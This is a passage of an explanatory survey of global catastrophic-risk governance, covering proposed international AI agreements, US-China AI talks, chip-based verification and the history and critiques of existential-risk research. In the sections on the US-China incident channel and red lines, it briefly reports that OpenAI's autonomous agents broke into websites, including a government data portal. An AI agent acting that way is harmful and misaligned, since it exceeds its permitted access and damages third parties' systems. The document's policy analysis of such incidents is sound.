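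Separate treaties and agencies give better protection. If a hostile government or movement captured one agency, the others would remain independent, and states could leave one treaty without leaving them all. Scattering authority among overlapping bodies also makes the whole system harder to take over, though Rhodes and Kemp treat it as a weakness. The 1946 plan to distribute atomic plants followed similar reasoning, since it would have left states able to defend themselves if the authority failed.

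But states that can defend themselves against an international authority can also defy it. Limited agencies therefore could not stop a determined great power, the case that most worries Bostrom. Such agencies could still do a good deal to reduce the risks from accidents, private groups and weaker states. Even these might be hard to negotiate. The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have dealt only with atomic energy, and Stalin still would not accept its inspectors.

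## What international agreements are proposed for advanced AI?

Rhodes and Kemp found no international law on human-level AI when they mapped global governance in 2019. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system a company or government may build. Governments have agreed on declarations, expert panels and a convention on human rights, and the United States and China are setting up a channel for warning each other about accidents.

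### What exists in late 2026

Four summits have produced most of the declarations. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed one in New Delhi a year later, but it contained only voluntary measures and little about catastrophe.

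The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts review the evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to report every year, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss its findings. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body covers military AI.

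The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding on states that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. The EU's AI Act is closer to a rule on dangerous systems. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce to sell the model in Europe.

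### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, with little result. They discussed it again during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) incorrectly described the 2026 discussions as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

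Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

The channel might be used to explain accidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents recently hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington could assure Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent a dangerous response, but only if the other side answers and believes the caller. In February 2023, China's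 defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators hoped to agree in November on common definitions of a major risk and of serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

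There is no public sign that the United States and China have settled any of this. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government has said publicly that the channel is in use.

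The main result of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was an oral understanding about weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major. The understanding is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has less written text behind it.

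Human involvement may also mean very little, since an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a strike isn't really making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would also set "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from handling accidents to preventing them.

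### Five kinds of agreement

Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed much more than a hotline. Their designs differ mainly in how much they would limit.

| Design | Who would join | What it would limit | How members would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | All UN members | Nothing | No checks needed |
| Inspection agency | At least the states with leading developers | Systems above a set size or ability | Audits and site visits |
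| Joint laboratory | States that pool money and chips | In the strict version, all advanced work elsewhere | Monitoring of large computing sites |
| Red lines | Ideally all states | Particular uses and behaviours | Tests before release, national regulators |
| Pause or cap | The United States and China first, then others | The scale of training, and some research | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence |

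**A scientific panel** is the only one of these proposals that has been set up. Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others proposed one in 2023, modelled on the panel that reviews climate science for governments, and a UN advisory body recommended one a year later. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated well once they knew where the danger began, which suggests why a panel could help. But an AI panel may not be able to identify that point, and a yearly report will often describe systems that newer ones have already replaced.

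**An inspection agency** would set safety standards and check that developers met them. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, and Guterres said he was open to the idea. But the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that already lead in AI, which is closer to what the Baruch Plan would have required of the Soviet Union.

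Robert Trager and colleagues, also writing in 2023, tried to avoid this by proposing that the agency certify governments instead of companies. Inspectors would check whether a country had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed certification, and might refuse to sell them chips. These penalties resemble the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but a customs officer can identify a refrigerator containing CFCs much more easily than a car designed with a forbidden AI model.

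**A joint laboratory** would bring governments' scientists together, as CERN does for particle physics. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a strict version, in which a single secure international institution would do all the most advanced AI work and such work would be banned everywhere else. This would end the race to build advanced AI if the ban held. Without the ban, a joint laboratory could still do useful safety research, but it would add another competitor.

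**Red lines** would ban specific uses and types of AI without restricting the rest of the industry. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to ban included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. That deadline is about to pass without an agreement.

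Red lines are easier to negotiate than a cap because a state can accept one without giving up much that it wants. Bans on uses, such as putting AI in charge of missiles, resemble existing arms agreements. Bans on behaviour differ because a developer can break one by accident. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into a government portal without the company intending it. A rule against such behaviour must therefore specify what tests a developer has to run beforehand and how much doubt is acceptable.

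**A pause or cap** would stop developers from building more capable systems until they know how to control them. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would be the founding members, and would restrict other countries' access to chips and press them to join.

The draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. People could keep using existing systems. Members would register their chips and move any group of more than 16 advanced chips to monitored sites. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more powerful or makes cheating easier. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force against a state that went ahead anyway. The team thinks the agreement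 would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but says there is no political will for it.

### How anyone could check

Most of these designs rely on the fact that training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips. Few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and track them to their data centres, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

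A simple calculation shows what they would be looking for. The number of chips needed for a training run is

N = C / (r × t)

Here C is the total number of operations, r is the number each chip performs per second and t is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common chip introduced in 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. For a run lasting 90 days:

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips needed |
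|---|---|---|
| At the limit in the 2025 draft | 10²⁴ | About 320 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 6,400 |
| Grok 4, a leading model of 2025 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 160,000 |

Satellites can see a site with 160,000 chips, which uses as much electricity as a city, but a site with 320 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Verification is therefore fairly promising for an agreement that stops developers from going beyond today's largest models, and much harder for one that tries to push them back below GPT-4.

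Even a small error in the chip register could matter. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough to train another GPT-4 in two months. Smugglers have already moved some American chips to places where they are not supposed to be. China is also building its own supply, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

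Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out without handing a company's secrets to inspectors:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the record.
4. They rerun short pieces of the training, on computers both sides trust, to make sure the record is genuine.

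Random checks are effective against large-scale cheating. If a developer secretly uses a fraction f of its chips and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance of missing the cheating is (1 − f)ⁿ. If the developer misuses 1% of its chips and inspectors check 300, that chance is about 5%. But the checks work only on chips that the inspectors know about.

The chips would need new features for this, which rivals may not trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether one of its chips contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. A chip that sends data to an inspector is hard to distinguish from one that sends data to a foreign intelligence service, so both sides would need to be able to examine the design.

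Large projects also need hundreds of staff, any of whom might report a violation. An agreement could require states to protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview employees in private. These measures would probably work better in California than in a Chinese military laboratory. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before a defector revealed its scale.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and watch for unusual power use and chip purchases without anybody's permission. But they may be unwilling to reveal how they got their information, so other members of an agreement might not believe an accusation.

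*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. It also warned that some of the technology does not exist yet and nobody has tested the rest against a determined opponent.

Better training methods would weaken every check. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 320 chips to train now would take 40 in two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore restricts research too. But limits on research are hard to verify, because inspectors cannot count ideas and a team of ten people leaves little for satellites to detect.

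### The turn towards slowing down

Calls to slow AI development used to come mainly from outside the leading companies. In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause the largest training runs for six months, but none did. In 2026, some of the companies' own leaders began to ask for coordination. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

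Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and said his company would match that commitment. On 23 September both men briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers. The companies still compete for customers and investors, and the step they adopted on their own is the least burdensome, because evaluators can report that a system is dangerous without slowing anyone down.

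In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Trump's position has changed less. Three days after the Security Council briefing, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though he said people had to watch some bad elements. A day later he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. He may see no contradiction, since a promise between two presidents does not require an international body. Xi has been more consistent in public. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)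 reports that he urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he repeated in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. Supporting this principle is easy for him while there is no text that would bind Chinese developers.

The US government has chosen voluntary controls at home. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that has no legal force. On 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If Trump promised Xi that American companies would test their models in a certain way, he would need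 some means of making them do it, and the auditors are the closest thing he has at present.

### Would slowing down only help China?

Amodei himself accepts a limit on what democracies can do alone. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. The time that this allows is easy to work out. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its former speed while China carries on. China catches up after

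L / (1 − s)

months. With a lead of six months, that is 12 months at half speed or 24 months at three-quarters speed. In both cases American developers have by then lost six months of progress, so six months is all the extra time that slowing down alone can buy. If both countries slow down together, there is no such limit, and this is the main argument for an agreement.

The calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. But Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, partly by training their own systems on those models' answers. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow too, and the American lead would last longer than calculated.

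Many in Washington want a larger lead before they consider any of these agreements. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how large it would have to be, and nobody could say. She infers from American policy that the answer is always "larger", even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and single successes for the state of the whole industry. In her view, "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason to do nothing.

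She may be too quick to treat the fear as a psychological problem. Bessent argues that America's lead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use, and a government that could not verify the other side's restraint would have some reason to want a margin for error. The fear also affects what governments offer. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. China objected to the controls, which might slow its AI but also give it a reason to see American talk of safety as a way to keep it behind.

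Whether the two countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether either thinks it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

Governments might restrain each other by threats even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to giving the rival permanent dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter anyone from trying. Deterrence would require each side to know how far the other had got. Inspectors face the same problem, but a mistake would do much more harm under deterrence.

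### Power, lost benefits and doubts about the danger

Some critics think an agreement would be more dangerous than the technology. If a joint laboratory held the only advanced AI, whoever took it over would gain great power, which would revive the danger of a world tyranny. A cap led by two countries would also preserve the current international order. Governments in India or Brazil could reasonably object, as some did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the leading countries were denying others what they already had. China has been courting other countries with AI models that anyone can download. These models would become less attractive if Beijing agreed to a cap, and no agreement could recall the copies already in circulation.

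These objections apply much less to a hotline or to red lines, which leave control of the technology spread among many parties. They also apply to a world without an agreement, because the race could leave one company or government far ahead of everybody else.

Slowing AI development would delay benefits as well as dangers. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI could prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of about 0.007 points would be enough. People who put the existential risk from AI at 10%, as Ord does, will usually think a well-run pause could reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the pause would not be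 worthwhile on the first set of numbers even if it removed the whole risk.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the size of the risk, and some experts doubt that it is existential. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt. They oppose policies that keep AI in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard fails. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

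Systems have improved quickly since they wrote that, and a group of agents that breaks into a government website is not much like electricity. But rapid progress does not show that a system could or would end humanity. Governments can act on several of the smaller proposals without settling that question. For example, a Chinese official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still has reason to want a phone call if an American agent gets loose in a Chinese power grid.

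## How has research on existential risk governance developed?

Existential risk became a research field of its own only after 2002. Before that, scientists studied single dangers, mostly nuclear weapons and pollution, and pressed governments to control them. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) treat those scientists as forerunners and divide the field into three waves: a philosophical programme that Bostrom began in 2002, an expansion after 2009 with money and recruits from the effective altruism movement, and a later turn towards studying the systems that make societies vulnerable. Sundaram and Mani summarise this account but count the earlier scientists as the first wave and Bostrom's programme as the second.

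The waves overlap, and many researchers have worked in more than one. SJ Beard and Émile Torres took part in the history they describe. Beard works at the Cambridge centre that produced much of the systems research, and Torres is now one of the best-known critics of longtermism. Unsurprisingly, they find fewer faults in the latest wave.

### Scientists who raised the alarm

In 1945 scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947, represents its board's judgement, rather than a measurement, of how close the world is to destroying itself. The clock began at seven minutes to midnight, moved back to 17 minutes in 1991 and stood at 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest yet. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War a place to discuss disarmament.

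Many of these scientists wanted a much stronger international authority. Einstein, for example, argued that only a supranational organisation should possess nuclear weapons. The scientists were less interested in helping people survive a disaster. Beard and Torres observe that they often opposed civil defence and famine relief, partly because they doubted these measures would work and partly because they thought protection would make governments less careful. This may help explain why existing treaties contain much more about weapons than about feeding survivors.

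Some scientists also sought publicity. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine before he and four colleagues published their model in a scientific journal. According to Beard and Torres, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, though a courteous remark between leaders is weak evidence about why the arms race slowed.

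Geology made such warnings more believable. Until the 1980s many scientists doubted that sudden global catastrophes happened, and thought that apparent mass extinctions might be gaps in the fossil record. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the upper atmosphere with dust. Around 1990 researchers identified a huge crater in Mexico, which persuaded most doubters.

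### Bostrom's programme and effective altruism

Bostrom's 2002 paper brought these separate dangers under one heading. He sorted them by outcome:

- "Bangs" are sudden extinctions.
- "Crunches" leave people alive but permanently unable to develop further.
- "Shrieks" produce an advanced civilisation that achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable.
- "Whimpers" are advanced civilisations that slowly lose whatever made them worth having.

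He also proposed a rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. The rule drew on the total view of population ethics and on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

Bostrom and his colleagues mostly arrived at practical advice the way the scientists had, by listing hazards, tracing how each might lead to catastrophe and looking for places to interrupt the chain. They also used a more unusual tool, the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had defended at length. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. If there will be 200 billion in all, a person picked at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion. If there will be 100 trillion, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Finding ourselves among the first 100 billion therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to 1.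 The argument works only if we can treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and most people outside the field doubt that. Even if the argument is sound, a government could not use it to work out which danger to prevent.

The effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good, grew quickly after Ord co-founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. This test favoured AI and engineered pandemics over nuclear war and climate change, which already had plenty of researchers. The ideas in the 2017 report to diplomats were scored in a similar way. Beard and Torres thought that by 2020 a large share of researchers in the field, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists.

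### Vulnerability and cascades

Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy asked instead why some shocks destroy a society and others do not. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh asked how far the Earth's systems could change before people could no longer adapt. In 2018, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas of the University of Copenhagen divided risk into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. For a supervolcano, the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is dependence on each year's harvest, and the exposure is the loss of sunlight that connects the two. On this view, a fairly small shock could cause a catastrophe if the society it hit was fragile enough.

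Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, argued that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, involve impressive technology and fit neatly into one academic discipline. She wanted more work on "unsexy" ones such as soil loss, overfishing and water shortages, which build up slowly and have many causes. Her list also includes overpopulation, which shows that slow dangers can be misjudged too. In 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, but famine on that scale never came.

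Systems research shows governments more places to intervene, but the many connections it describes make it hard to decide what to do first or to test whether a model is right. Beard and Torres concede that other researchers have applied Baum and Handoh's framework only informally.

### The institutes

Most of this work took place in a handful of small institutes:

| Institute | Founded | What became of it |
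|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, California | 2000 | Moved from technical research to AI governance and public warnings |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, United States | 2011 | A small think tank that helped to start the systems research |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2011 or 2012 | The main university centre for systems research |
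| Global Challenges Foundation, Sweden | 2012 | Published Rhodes and Kemp's map of global governance |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | 2014 | Campaigns mainly on AI |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2018 | Closed in 2025 |

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, had rich supporters but closed because Oxford would not keep it. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Some of its governance research continued because its programme on AI governance had become an independent organisation in 2021.

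### How large is the field?

Sundaram and Mani searched two databases of academic literature for publications up to 2024:

| Search term | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk" | 455 | 244 |
| "Global catastrophic risk" | 131 | 76 |

Publications in Scopus became much more common after about 2010. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature, other European countries for 38.8%, South and Southeast Asia for 3.6%, South America for 3.4% and Africa for 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in two countries counts towards both.

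The totals include some irrelevant papers and omit many relevant ones. A business article about "existential risks" to an industry can match the search, while a study of nuclear winter or vaccine policy that never uses the phrase does not. The search covered only academic work in English, so it missed the think-tank reports, forum posts and shared documents where much of the field's writing appears. The literature on nuclear arms control is far larger than these totals, and much of it predates the term "existential risk". Bostrom's complaint that academics had published more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction has the same weakness.

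One remedy is to let people judge relevance instead of relying on a phrase. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes a chapter on TERRA, a partly automated literature review in which volunteers judge which papers are relevant and software looks for more.

In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues grouped papers presented as existential risk research by how many references they shared. They found ten clusters: governance, foundational texts, AI, climate change, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. The size of the governance cluster probably understates interest in the subject, since a paper on AI treaties may cite mostly AI research and fall in the AI cluster. Nuclear war has no cluster, although it accounts for most mentions of existential risk in UN documents. Specialists in nuclear weapons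 have their own journals and little need for the newer term "existential risk".

Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on global catastrophic or existential risk. But their own appendix lists a graduate school of human survivability at Kyoto University and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University among university institutes "mainly dedicated" to these risks. The Kyoto school arguably does not count because it trains leaders for many fields, but the Peking centre is harder to exclude. In Africa, the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains researchers to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. The claim is therefore too strong, though the publication figures clearly show that the field is very unevenly spread.

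### From lists of dangers to the work of governments

The contents of two collections show how the field has changed. In Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the chapters on particular risks are grouped into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. One of the four parts of Beard and Hobson's collection is about policy and institutions. It contains Rhodes and Kemp's map and chapters on nuclear disarmament diplomacy, responsibility for autonomous weapons, the representation of future generations in British policy and the funding of dangerous industries.

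Once researchers had mapped the institutions, they could ask who was supposed to act. Sundaram and Mani think this is almost impossible to know for certain because none of these catastrophes has happened yet, but they expect most of the responsibility to fall on national governments, as it does in smaller disasters. International law partly answers this question by requiring countries to prevent serious harm to other countries, but it seldom specifies which ministry must keep stockpiles or make decisions.

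Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed a way of dividing up the work. Governments can try to stop a disaster from starting, stop it from growing into a global catastrophe, or make sure that some people survive the worst. If the chances of failure at these three stages are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total risk. A country with no influence over foreign laboratories could therefore do as much good by halving the chance that an outbreak spreads worldwide as by halving the chance that one begins. The real probabilities are unknown, and some disasters would defeat all three defences at once, but the scheme helps show which body is responsible for which stage.

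National risk assessments are an obvious place to use such work. In Britain, a House of Lords committee took evidence from Cambridge researchers and concluded in 2021 that the government's assessment dealt poorly with unlikely but extreme risks and with failures that spread from one system to another. To build lasting contacts between researchers and officials, the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, set up a network of academics and policymakers. Such groups could also study real failures in the response to COVID-19. In a research agenda, Jochem Rietveld and colleagues blamed rivalry between leaders for measures that came late or never came.

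The literature on AI governance has grown large enough to need its own surveys. In 2023 Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models, which range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. Researchers have produced many more designs than tests of whether those designs would work.

### An American law and its assessment

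The clearest example of a national law that adopts the field's ideas is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed it. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk. They must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, and include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether it will rise or fall over the next ten.

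FEMA must also add plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to the government's disaster procedures, and then test the plans in an exercise. The Act created duties to report, plan and rehearse, but no new powers over citizens. Its use of the term "existential risk" suggests that researchers had some influence, but COVID-19 had also given Congress reasons to act. Sundaram and Mani note that it is unclear how Congress chose the dangers the Act lists as examples.

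The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of the human-caused dangers. Most researchers in the field agree, and RAND's conclusion about those dangers relies on the same thin evidence as their views.

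A ten-year interval is fine for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI. The assessment also does not require anyone to reduce the risks it describes. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a larger role for state and local governments in preparing for disasters. That may suit floods and storms, but a county cannot plan for several years of failed harvests around the world.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

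The fullest criticism of the field came from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes when they first circulated *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) in December 2021. They attack what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

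Cremer and Kemp object that few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results (a 2020 survey put the figure at about 31%), and the total view is only one version of it. An unpopular view can still be right, but they argue that it is risky to let one contested view define the danger for everyone. Under Bostrom's definition, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

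Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential. He suggests first making the world safe and then taking a long time to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell what threatens our potential before we know what it is. They recommend separating the ethics of extinction from the study of what might cause it. That separation seems right for most purposes, because people who disagree about the value of future generations can still agree about how a virus spreads.

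They also point out that only a few donors fund the field. By December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given more than $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for work on risks from AI. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the software millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins that the institute valued at about $666 million.

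Relying on a few large donors has proved dangerous to the field's stability. In 2022 a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $160 million in a few months, then disappeared when the exchange collapsed that November. It is harder to establish whether donors also distort the field's conclusions. Cremer wrote that colleagues had argued over whether to publish the critique and whether it would lose their institutes funding. Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers have withheld criticism. These accounts are good evidence that researchers feared how funders would react, but they do not show that a funder ever punished anyone.

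Cremer and Kemp argue that the field favours speculative hazards because it looks for a single one that could kill everyone. Researchers know a great deal about the climate, which limits the scenarios they can propose, but little evidence constrains scenarios about future AI. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much climate change adds to the total risk instead of whether it is an existential risk. This question is better but no easier to answer, because it needs the same kind of probability estimates that they distrust elsewhere.

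Cremer and Kemp make a stronger argument about tiny probabilities. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but multiplying even a tiny probability by such a large reward seems to justify handing over the wallet. Calculations about trillions of future people can go wrong in the same way. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility, though someone would have to choose the threshold.

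To show how dominant the older approach was, they report that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while Liu, Lauta and Maas's paper had 24. Bostrom's papers had been available for about 19 and 8 years, and the other paper for about three. Measured in citations per paper per year, the ratio falls from more than 40 to about five.

### Remedies that could do harm

The most important part of the critique for governance is that fear of extinction could justify almost any measure. Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders move an issue out of ordinary politics and into national security, where secrecy and exceptional powers are easier to defend. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which greatly expanded surveillance and detention. Nuclear weapons had already led Americans to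 accept great secrecy and to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

One study found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may make disasters deadlier, but governments may also claim more powers when they see a disaster going badly, and no measure of severity fully captures that.

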